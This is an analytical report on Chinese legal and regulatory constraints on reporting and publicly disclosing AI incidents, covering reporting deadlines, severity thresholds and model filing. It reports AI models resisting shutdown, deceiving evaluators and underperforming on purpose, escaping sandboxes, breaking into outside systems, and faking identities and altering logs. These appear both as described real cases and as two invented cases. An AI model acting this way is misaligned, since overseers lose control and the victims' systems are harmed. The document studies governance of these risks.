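# Chinese legal and political constraints on public disclosure of AI incidents

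## How Chinese AI firms are overseen, and who might learn of an incident

Chinese rules on cybersecurity, data, state secrets, software flaws and online speech all affect what an AI company discloses when one of its systems turns out to be dangerous. No single law governs such disclosure, and officials wrote most of these rules with other problems in mind. Some require the developer to tell an agency, while others restrict what the company, its employees or a journalist can tell anybody else. As a result, the state may learn of a serious problem well before the public does, or the public may never learn of it.

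### The developers and their overseers

Large platform companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent train advanced models alongside their older businesses, as does the electronics maker Huawei. The start-ups best known abroad are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.AI (the GLM models). The state also builds models through its telecoms operators and laboratories it funds, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Officials said at a January 2026 press conference that more than 200 outside organisations were using general-purpose models from China Mobile and China Telecom (Quanzhou Evening News, 2026). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models. Probably only a handful of their makers are close enough to the frontier to face the harder questions about dangerous models.

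Ownership makes some difference to disclosure. The Party appoints the heads of the biggest state-owned companies, and a state laboratory is more likely than a start-up to be working on something already secret. But private companies answer to the same regulators.

The regulator Chinese AI firms deal with most is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC is both a government agency and a Party office, because its staff also serve the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. Policing online content has always been a large part of its work. According to Sheehan and Singer, controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy,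 discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

Two technical bodies, the national computer emergency response centre and the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), work under the CAC. TC260 writes AI safety standards. Companies take part in this work, and Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. Economic Daily's *以安全治理护航人工智能产业创新* (2026) reported that a third version came out in September 2026.

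The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has a different outlook because it promotes the technology industry as well as regulating parts of it. It runs the national system for reporting software vulnerabilities, and its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests AI models. The legislature removed the minister, Li Lecheng, on 6 November 2026, and Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) gave no reason for his removal.

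Four more bodies matter, though none of them began with AI in mind:

- The Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, investigates computer crime and inspects network security. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the victim would normally go to the police.
- The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-espionage. It would take an interest if a finding reached foreigners, or if a foreign service might exploit it.
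- The National Administration of State Secrets Protection, the secrecy administration, supervises how official bodies and their contractors classify information and looks into leaks.
- The Party's Central Propaganda Department directs the news media, including on what not to cover.

The CAC has reason to want early and full reports from developers, while the state security ministry and the secrecy administration have reason to want as few people as possible to read them. A developer unsure which of these agencies will care most can limit its risk by reporting to the authorities and publishing nothing.

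### Laws, rules, standards and Party instructions

The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council (the cabinet) issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries, alone or jointly, issue rules, which rank below regulations. A lower text may not contradict a higher one. Guidelines and standards rank below rules.

A rule's legal rank limits the penalties it can carry. A ministry rule can by itself provide only for warnings, public criticism and small fines, while a law can impose much heavier penalties. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, a network operator (anyone who owns, runs or provides services over a network, which includes nearly every AI company) can be fined up to 10 million yuan if its neglect has especially grave consequences. The individuals directly responsible can be fined up to 1 million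 yuan each. Zou (2026), in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, presents the amendment as the legislature catching up with the ministries, which had already issued rules on deep synthesis (AI-made faces, voices and video) and generative AI.

The law's new Article 20 is its only article devoted to AI. As quoted by Jin (2026) in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, it commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The article states policy and does not require developers to report a dangerous model, so any such duty has to come from elsewhere in the law or from lower-level rules.

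On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion giving guidance on AI disputes. Zou explains that, under the opinion, liability for harm from AI generally requires fault, and judges weigh the setting, the system's degree of autonomy and the transparency of the technology.

Standards are the lowest tier, and most are voluntary on paper, but a voluntary standard becomes hard to ignore once a regulator uses it to decide whether a product may launch. Guidance can also become obligatory quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after the first version of the framework, and that by October 2025 some of the planned standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were already in effect.

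China has no general AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed on 4 November 2026. The day before, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. According to Xinhua, the legislative session that closed on 6 November adopted several new laws and amended 15 others. No AI law was among them, but the session did amend the Emergency Response Law, which covers how officials handle disasters and other emergencies.

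Party instructions fall outside this ranking, but in practice they can override much of it. The amended Cybersecurity Law gives them some legal footing because Article 3 now places cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party and the "overall national security concept", Xi's doctrine that security extends well beyond defence to politics, the economy and technology. Zhang, in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障*, describes the intended arrangement: Party committees lead, the government takes responsibility, companies cooperate and the public takes part. An order from propaganda officials to drop a story is not law, but an editor cannot realistically challenge it in court and can lose their job for ignoring it. AI companies face similar pressure because they need the CAC's goodwill for every product they launch. The statutes show what a developer is formally free to publish, but officials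 can override them with a phone call, so outsiders find it hard to predict what a developer can publish in practice.

### What Chinese leaders say about losing control of AI

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text of his speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He also wanted governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Loss of control is the situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

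Chinese officials had raised the idea before. The 2024 version of the framework, written under CAC guidance, included the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. In July, Xi himself raised it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, called this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI; in January he had raised the subject at a Politburo session about future technologies in general.

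Arcesati also doubts that Xi means exactly what AI safety researchers mean, because "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Those doubts seem fair, though the Chinese word Xi used for loss of control, *shikong*, is harder to read as a point about supply chains. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more capability testing before launch and stricter limits on what developers may release. If that happens, regulators will see more of what companies know about their models before launch.

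The second statement came from the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, in a magazine that the CAC publishes. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, with a supervision platform for monitoring and early warning, stronger security reviews and faster work on AI-specific laws. The dangers he listed come mostly from hostile people: political rumours, cyberattacks, foreign intelligence agencies collecting sensitive data, and Chinese users leaking it through foreign AI products. China Daily's list does not include a model escaping its developer. Chen's article is therefore good evidence that the security services want closer supervision of AI, but weaker evidence that they share Xi's worry.

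Officials treat AI safety as part of national security, and the People's Daily essay *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) calls AI a key variable affecting it. This brings AI safety attention and money but also invites secrecy. Xi, speaking in Shanghai, warned other countries against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, points out in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that Chen wanted full enforcement of the Counter-Espionage Law alongside the Cybersecurity Law. Hengesbaugh suggests that Chinese developers ask themselves what they would personally face if one of their agents escaped its test environment or hacked a government agency, and guesses that they would not fare well. That fear should make developers more careful, but it could equally make them quieter. Neither Xi's speech nor China Daily's account of Chen's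 article mentions telling the public when something goes wrong.

### Findings, incidents and who might hear of them

An *AI incident* is an event outside testing in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. A *safety finding* is something a developer learns in its own testing or training that shows a model to be dangerous, even if no one has been harmed. Rules about incidents usually apply when an event occurs, such as a break-in, leak or outage, so they may not cover a finding that involves no event.

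Under the definitions above, a test result becomes an incident once the model's actions harm, or nearly harm, somebody outside the test. Hu Naying, who works on AI safety governance at CAICT, described models that overstepped their limits during tests and reached real systems in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *AI越界警示* (2026). One model invented false identities to push malicious code into a real open-source project, then altered its activity records when people grew suspicious. CAICT ran its own replication tests, and some frontier models again exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu did not name the models or their makers. Hu also cautioned that fetching public test materials is far less harmful than intruding on a working system, and that some evaluations switch off the safeguards an ordinary user would meet.

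Two invented cases help to show where the rules bite.

**Case A.** A developer finds in internal tests that an unreleased model resists human control. For example, the model might disable the program meant to shut it down and then hide that it did so. This is only a safety finding, because nobody outside the company is affected.

In **Case B**, a developer has released an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. The agent breaks into other organisations' computers. This is an AI incident, and the victims may notice it before the developer does.

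Cases A and B both have rough counterparts in 2026. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the sandbox, or sealed test environment, that the British AI Security Institute was testing it in, The Straits Times reported. This resembles Case A, except that outsiders ran the test and Moonshot had already launched the model. In July, agents belonging to the American developer OpenAI escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is close to Case B, although the agents were not a product that a customer was using.

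Five audiences might learn of either case, in different ways. *Regulators* can demand reports and inspect a company. *Affected users*, who can reasonably include organisations that an agent has attacked, may hold evidence of their own. Hugging Face, for example, investigated its break-in itself, using Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone can run it). The *general public* will learn of a case only if somebody publishes it and nobody takes the publication down.

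*Foreign researchers* can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. They also meet Chinese colleagues. In April 2026, scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met in London and signed a joint statement on AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). But a joint statement on a general risk reveals much less than a company's unpublished test results would, and Thorbecke argues for direct channels for American and Chinese companies and researchers to share safety information. *Foreign governments* may learn of an incident through diplomacy, which now includes an agreement with the United States, through their own intelligence services, or from victims on their territory.

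In Case B, then, the developer's silence might not keep the incident secret for long, particularly if some of the victims are abroad. In Case A, there is no victim to complain and no released model for outsiders to test, so all five audiences depend on the developer to disclose the incident unless an employee talks or someone steals the records. Hu wrote that China's methods for evaluating risks at the research and testing stage still need work, as do its arrangements for reporting safety incidents, which suggests that the state is not yet well placed to find out for itself.

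## What developers must report to regulators

Chinese AI companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours. The duty depends on harm to a network or data, so it applies much more clearly to an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers than to a developer's discovery that its own model is dangerous.

### What counts as an incident

The main text is the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures ("the Measures"), which has 14 articles. The CAC issued it on 11 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* is a full English translation. Higher-level laws already required companies to report incidents, and Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) concludes that the Measures add no new substantive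 obligations and only specify the procedure, timing and content of reports. That seems right, though a duty to report "in accordance with regulations" has little force without a deadline.

Under Article 12, a cybersecurity incident is an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and that has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause can be anything, including a person, an attack, a vulnerability, a software or hardware fault, or a natural disaster. The definition doesn't mention AI, but it could cover an agent that deletes a customer's database, whether the fault lay in the model, its tools or the user's instructions. Alarming behavior by a model inside a sealed test falls outside the definition because it harms no network or data.

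The Measures apply to network operators. This category is wide because, as Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* explains, Chinese law treats almost any system of computers that collects, stores, transmits or processes information as a network. An AI laboratory that runs its own computing cluster is probably a network operator even if it has no customers. The developer in Case A is therefore very likely subject to the Measures, but it has no incident to report.

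### How serious an incident must be

The operator must grade the incident as general, relatively major, major or particularly major to determine whether it has to report it. The Measures do not require operators to report general incidents.

An annex describes each level in broad terms and then lists thresholds. Meeting any one of them is normally enough to place an incident at that level. The table lists the thresholds most likely to matter to an AI company, taken from Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

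| Harm | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss (yuan) | 5 million | 20 million | 100 million |
| Critical infrastructure wholly out of action | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Main functions of critical infrastructure out of action | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
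| Views of illegal content planted on a hacked platform | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

An incident is also relatively major if it disrupts essentials such as water, power, transport or medical care for more than 100,000 people, or for 30% of the population of a city-level region.

Advisers disagree on some details. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, puts the lowest infrastructure thresholds at 30 minutes and two hours, but Morgan Lewis and Mayer Brown give the shorter times in the table. Mayer Brown also reads the rules as making any leak of important data a relatively major incident, while Morgan Lewis and Zhong Lun add the condition that the leak threatens national security and social stability. Important data is by definition data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest, so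 the two readings may rarely lead to different classifications.

None of these thresholds measures what would worry an AI safety researcher, such as how many systems an agent entered, how long it acted unsupervised or whether it resisted attempts to stop it. Each level also has a catch-all for other threats to national security, social order, economic development or the public interest. An escaped agent that had caused less than 5 million yuan in losses could fall under the catch-all, but the operator would have to decide that itself, within hours and with incomplete information.

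JETRO thinks Japanese companies in China are unlikely to reach the reporting threshold because they hold limited amounts of important data and personal information. The same is probably true of a small AI laboratory, but a company whose chatbot has tens of millions of users could reach the million-person threshold through one badly configured database.

### Who reports to whom, and how fast

Article 4 sets a different route for each kind of operator.

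| Operator | First report goes to | Operator's deadline | Onward report if the incident is major or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure operator | The department protecting its sector, and the police | 1 hour | To the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central state body or an institution directly under it | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours | To the national CAC within 1 hour |
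| Any other network operator | The provincial CAC office | 4 hours | To the national CAC within 1 hour |

Most AI developers fall in the bottom row. The state telecoms operators that build models are more likely to face the one-hour deadline for at least some of their systems, because the Cybersecurity Law lists public telecommunications among the sectors for critical infrastructure protection.

*China slaps 1-hour deadline on reporting serious cyber incidents* (Dissent, 2025) repeats a press report by Paul Kunert that wrongly applied the one-hour deadline to network operators generally. Article 4 sets the 30-minute and one-hour onward deadlines for the agencies that receive a company's report, but JETRO's table wrongly presents them as deadlines for companies. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the CAC in Beijing hears of a major incident at an ordinary company about five hours after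 the company discovers it.

The initial report can be short. It must identify the organisation and the affected system, and describe the time, place, type and level of the incident, the harm so far and the company's response. The company can add the rest later:

- the likely course of the incident and further harm
- a preliminary view of the cause
- leads for investigators, including the attack path and the vulnerabilities involved
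- the next steps, and any help the company wants

Sources disagree on how soon "later" is. China Law Library gives 24 hours, JETRO and the legal blog Inside Privacy give 72 hours, and Mayer Brown and Zhong Lun say only that the company must act promptly. The 72-hour deadline may come from the reporting form rather than the Measures, because it appears in a note on JETRO's copy of the form. A cautious company can work to the 24-hour deadline.

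The operator must submit a full review within 30 days of finishing its response to the incident, covering causes, harm, responsibility, corrective work and lessons learned. This could be the most informative document written about an AI incident, because it would probably have to explain how the model got past its safeguards. The operator submits it through the same channel as the first report, and the Measures do not require the operator or the CAC to publish it.

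Companies can report by hotline, WeChat, email, fax or the national computer emergency response centre's website. Operators must also contractually require their security and maintenance suppliers to tell them about incidents. The Measures encourage outside organisations and individuals to report serious incidents, so the authorities may hear of one from someone other than the developer.

Other regulators can add their own requirements. MIIT has a trial emergency plan for data security incidents in industry and information technology, with its own four incident levels. It applies when data is tampered with, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used, so one data theft from an AI company could involve both the CAC and MIIT.

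### Penalties for silence and credit for reporting

The Measures set no fines of their own and refer regulators to higher laws. Under Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an operator that fails to report an incident can be fined 10,000 to 50,000 yuan even if the failure causes no harm. The range rises to 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if the failure harms cybersecurity or the operator refuses to correct it. The maximum is 2 million yuan for severe consequences, such as a large data leak, and 10 million yuan for exceptionally severe ones. JETRO notes that before the amendment, regulators could fine an operator only after harm or a refusal to correct the failure.

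If an incident involves personal information, Zhong Lun warns that failing to report it may also breach the Personal Information Protection Law. Fines under that law can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, and the turnover-based fine is the greater risk for a large platform company. Individual managers can face fines and temporary bans from senior posts.

Under Article 10 of the Measures, an operator that reports an incident late, incompletely or falsely, or conceals it, faces heavier penalties if serious harm results. Article 11 offers leniency, and possibly full exemption, to an operator that had taken reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, reduced the harm and reported on time. A company that has had a serious incident therefore has good reason to tell the CAC quickly, but it gains nothing under either article by telling anyone else.

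### Telling users is not telling the public

Three laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, require companies to notify the people an incident affects. When personal information has leaked or may have leaked, Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law requires the operator to take remedial measures, inform users promptly and report to the authorities. Article 29 of the Data Security Law requires the same after a data security incident, whether or not the data is personal.

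Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which JETRO quotes, sets out the most detailed duty. A notice must cover the kinds of information involved, the cause and possible harm, what the company has done, what the individual can do, and how to contact the company. The company can skip the notice if its measures have effectively averted the harm, but the authorities can still require one if they think harm is possible.

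A company that leaks the chat records of 2 million people and recovers the only leaked copy before anyone reads it might tell the CAC but none of those people. When it does have to notify individuals, it owes notice only to those whose data leaked, not to a researcher who never used the product or a competitor whose model might have the same weakness. The required contents concern the data and how people can protect themselves, so a company could comply without explaining that an agent had ignored an instruction to stop.

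A notice sent to millions of people will leak, so in the biggest cases notification may differ from publication mainly in how much detail it gives. The difference matters more in small cases, or when the victims are a few companies that also prefer to keep the incident quiet.

The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations (*网络数据安全管理条例*) come slightly closer to requiring public disclosure. Under Article 11, a company whose data incident harms people or organisations must notify the interested parties, and it may do so by phone, text message, email or public announcement. A company that can reach all of them by text message therefore does not have to make a public announcement.

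Public warnings are mostly the government's job. Under Article 53 of the Cybersecurity Law, the CAC coordinates the release of official monitoring and early-warning information. Article 57 calls for the prompt release of warnings relevant to the public after an incident. This gives officials a duty to warn people about dangers they may need to avoid, but it does not give anyone a right to see the company's report to regulators.

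Stock exchanges could also require disclosure. Cao Xingquan and Zhang Yongsen (2026), legal scholars at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, find that Chinese exchanges have so far added cybersecurity to their disclosure requirements only tentatively, through self-regulatory guidelines. They argue that voluntary disclosure has failed and that listed companies should have to disclose cybersecurity incidents and how they manage the risk, with some exceptions. Their proposal would help investors in listed AI companies, but it would do little to make privately owned laboratories disclose incidents, and it concerns cybersecurity rather than dangerous model behaviour as such.

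### Product defects and illegal content

Some reporting duties begin with a discovery rather than an incident, so they are more likely to cover safety findings. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires providers of network products and services that discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in them to fix the problem immediately and promptly inform users and the authorities in accordance with regulations. This duty applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw.

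Article 10 of the Network Data Security Management Regulations repeats this duty and adds that the company must report the risk to the authorities within 24 hours if it endangers national security or the public interest. These regulations took effect on 1 January 2025 and rank above the Measures. They are probably the best basis in current law for requiring a developer to report a dangerous model before it has harmed anyone.

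It is unclear whether they reach that far. "Security defect" in these texts usually means a software weakness that lets an intruder in or makes a system fail. A tendency to deceive evaluators is a different kind of defect, though a regulator could reasonably call it an "other risk", particularly in an agent with access to customers' computers. The duty also concerns products and services that a company provides, so it may not cover an unreleased model, which has no users to inform.

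The only reporting duty written specifically for generative AI concerns content. Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. If a user is exploiting the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records, and report the activity. Article 14 extends to AI an older duty that requires online platforms to delete and report prohibited material posted by users, which is now in Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law.

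Illegal content here means content that Chinese law prohibits, including incitement to subvert the state, fraud and pornography. A developer can therefore be required to report a chatbot's banned political statement however little harm it causes, but need not report a chatbot's attempt to copy itself to another server unless one of the other rules applies. The generative AI measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover laboratory work before launch.

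### Guidance that does not bind

TC260's documents come closest to describing dangerous AI behaviour, but they are only guidance. In September 2025 it published emergency response guidelines for generative AI services, which sort incidents into three types and four levels. The guidelines do not mention loss of control, which is odd because since 2024 TC260's own governance framework had covered AI that might replicate itself and seek power.

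The new version of that framework is much more direct. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes preventing loss of control as one of its five principles, in wording that closely follows Xi's July speech. The preface also raises the possibility that self-improving AI could develop at a speed, or in a direction, that people cannot foresee or control.

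TC260 lists behaviour that departs from expectations under the heading of model safety. A model pursuing a task might gain system privileges and outside resources without permission, get round its safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box on unintended autonomous behaviour describes models that kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. It also describes models that recognised that they were being evaluated, then performed worse on purpose or disguised what they had done. In other examples, models seeking better test scores broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems.

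The first part of that list matches Case A almost exactly. A separate passage on autonomous cyberattacks describes Case B, in which an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules, forms an intention to attack and carries out the attack. In serious cases, this causes widespread incidents without warning.

TC260 attributes the examples in the box to "industry reports" and names no developer. The examples look foreign, and none is identifiably Chinese. The one about breaking out to get a better score matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. The one about disabling a shutdown script resembles a widely reported 2025 experiment by the American group Palisade Research on an OpenAI model. Chinese regulators can evidently discuss this behaviour in public, at least when the models are foreign.

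*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from China National Radio's website (央广网), describes the internal management and emergency procedures companies should have to detect, locate and deal with problems. Safety requirements should apply at every stage from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which worked on the framework with other bodies, described a system of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Officials could then learn of a safety finding without an incident, provided the company assessed itself honestly or the outside test was good enough. Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official, told the broadcaster that routine professional testing of safety guardrails still has gaps.

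In the same report, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance wants industry bodies to pass incidents, notices and other shareable knowledge to security firms and organisations that buy AI. This would be useful because a bank running an agent needs to know if the same agent has misbehaved at another bank. But the information would circulate within an industry rather than publicly, and someone would still have to decide what was "shareable".

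Wen Yuheng, of the AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, said on CCTV's *新闻1+1* (2026) that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators can measure companies against it. No regulator can fine a developer simply for failing to follow the framework, but a developer that ignored it and then had an accident would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable precautions.

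The binding documents are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the State Council's data regulations, the 2023 generative AI measures and the incident reporting Measures. The TC260 emergency guidelines and Framework 3.0 are not binding, and the May 2026 guidelines on agents rank below ministry rules. The Cybersecurity Law's AI article only states policy and adds no reporting duty. Inside Privacy notes that the article has no implementation mechanisms.

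A general AI law could close the gap. Chinese legal scholars have published several drafts of one, but these are proposals and do not bind developers. To cover safety findings, an official bill would need a reporting duty that starts when a developer discovers a dangerous capability or tendency. A duty to report "AI safety incidents" could miss Case A entirely, even if it were strict, set a short deadline and carried heavy penalties.

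### Did China already require AI incident reporting?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, 2025) states that by July 2025 only China and the EU had mandated incident reporting for general-purpose AI, or models that can do many kinds of tasks. This is defensible for China, but it makes the Chinese rules sound more specific than they were.

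It cannot rest on the incident reporting Measures, which the CAC issued in September 2025, or on Framework 3.0. The binding rules available in July were the older duties in the three laws, the State Council's data regulations and the content-reporting duty in the generative AI measures. Only the content-reporting duty was written for AI, and it concerns illegal content and illegal use. The other rules apply to AI companies just as they do to online shops.

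The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents involving those models, although this duty began to apply only in August 2025. China had mandatory reporting rules that could cover some AI incidents, but it had no equivalent duty tied to the model itself, and the Measures have not created one.

### Case B: an agent breaks into other computers

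Suppose a released agent, working on an ordinary task, enters four organisations' systems.

- An online retailer loses records on 2 million customers. This is relatively major, so the retailer has four hours to tell its provincial CAC office, and it must notify the customers unless it has averted the harm.
- A power company designated as critical infrastructure loses its main functions for 40 minutes. This is also relatively major, but the deadline is one hour and the police hear at the same time.
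- A small software firm finds that the agent has copied its source code, with no measurable loss. This is probably a general incident, and the Measures require no report.
- A company in Singapore suffers the worst damage of all. Inside Privacy reads the Measures as limited to incidents within China's borders, so this break-in may not count.

The developer's duty to report is less clear than the victims'. The Measures most naturally cover the operator whose network was harmed, and the form in JETRO's guide includes details of the organisation where the incident occurred. But the agent probably ran on the developer's servers, and Article 2 is not limited to victims. Because concealment carries heavier penalties and prompt reporting may bring leniency, a sensible lawyer would advise the developer to report within four hours of learning of the incident at the retailer or the power company.

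The agent is a product on the market with a demonstrated security risk, so Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law should also require the developer to inform its users and the authorities. The 24-hour rule in the data regulations should apply as well if the risk endangers the public interest, as an attack on a power company surely does. The Measures also require operators to report suspected crimes to the police. The developer might argue that there was no crime because nobody intended the intrusion, but it would be taking a considerable risk by making that judgement alone.

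In Case B, the victims and the developer would therefore probably file several reports with at least two agencies. The developer's users and the retailer's customers should also hear something. No rule requires the developer to publish an account of what the agent did, or to warn other laboratories whose agents might do the same.

### Case A: a model resists control in the laboratory

In Case A, the developer's model disables the program meant to shut it down and hides that it did so, entirely within the company. The Measures and Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law, which sets the general duty to report incidents, apply only if there is harm to a network or data and an effect outside the company. Article 29 of the Data Security Law covers risks that have not yet caused harm, but it requires developers only to remedy those risks and to report incidents. No personal information has leaked,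 so the duty to report such leaks does not apply. The generative AI measures exclude models that the public cannot use, and a refusal to shut down is not illegal content in any case.

It would be a stretch to call the disabled shutdown program damage to an information system, because the program was part of the test and the definition also requires a negative effect on the state, society or the economy.

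The developer's main legal uncertainty is whether the product-defect rules apply. They probably do not if the model is unreleased and unrelated to anything on sale, but laboratories rarely build models that are unrelated to their products. If the developer already provides a public service that runs on an earlier version of the same model, and has reason to think that version behaves the same way, the finding concerns a product it provides. A regulator could then say that the 24-hour deadline began with the test result. There is no official guidance on whether resistance to control counts as a security risk under these rules, so a developer could reasonably reach either conclusion.

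Developers can report voluntarily, since the official form has boxes for latent security risks and abnormal events and lets an operator mark the level as "other". But Article 11 offers leniency only to companies handling incidents, so the CAC could respond to a volunteered finding by delaying the developer's launch.

Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law also lets provincial and national authorities require the relevant organisations and people to collect and report information when the risk of a cybersecurity incident rises. Officials would first need some reason to suspect this developer, and in Case A only the developer knows of one. Unless the defect rules apply, the developer probably wouldn't have to deal with the CAC about the model until it wants to launch and must go through the filing procedure.

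## Algorithm filing and what the register makes public

A Chinese developer normally first shows the CAC a new model when it files. There are two filing procedures, which people often confuse because both are called *bei'an* in Chinese. Algorithm filing began in 2022 and mostly registers services that already have users. Filing for public generative AI services began in 2023 and is much more demanding, because officials can try the model before launch.

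### Algorithm filing

The 2022 rules, translated in full in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), cover algorithms that recommend, rank, filter, dispatch or generate. A company has to file only if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly, that it could sway what people think or bring them together to act. The rules don't define either phrase, but a popular chatbot probably has at least one of these qualities.

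The company has 10 working days from launch to submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. The CAC's national or provincial office then has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the filing. Incomplete paperwork is the only ground for refusal listed in the rules. The company must also carry out a security assessment, and regulators can conduct their own and set a deadline for corrections.

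The deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, extended the filing requirement to AI-made media, including text. According to the English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the requirement also applies to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind somebody else's service. A laboratory that sells its model to an app maker may therefore have to file even though it has no users of its own. App stores must check an app's filing and security assessment.

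A company that hides relevant facts to obtain an algorithm filing can lose the filing and, in serious cases, be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Losing the filing would matter far more to a large developer than the fine.

### Filing for public generative AI services

The heavier procedure is based on Article 17 of the 2023 interim measures, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The article requires services with the same influence over opinion to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing, so on paper it hardly creates a new procedure. The draft was broader and would have made all providers apply to the CAC for an assessment before offering generative AI to the public (Library of Congress, 2023).

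In practice, the CAC runs something close to a licensing system, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. The developer tests its model against a bank of questions, regulators get access to the model before launch to check its performance, and both the provincial and national CAC offices must approve it.

The main document a developer submits is its assessment report. A 2024 technical document from TC260, published in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), told developers to mark each requirement "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". The requirements cover training data sources, keyword lists, test questions and the questions a model should refuse. Developers can do the assessment themselves or hire an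 outside firm.

The interim measures themselves set no deadline for officials. In Beijing, the average filing took two months by February 2026, after the city introduced one-on-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Services able to shape opinion or mobilise people, and suppliers of deep synthesis technology | Generative AI services for the mainland public with the same ability |
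| When | Within 10 working days after launch | Before launch |
| What the company provides | Basic facts, a self-assessment report and a text for publication | A safety assessment report and access to the model |
| Who examines it | National or provincial CAC office | Provincial and national CAC offices |
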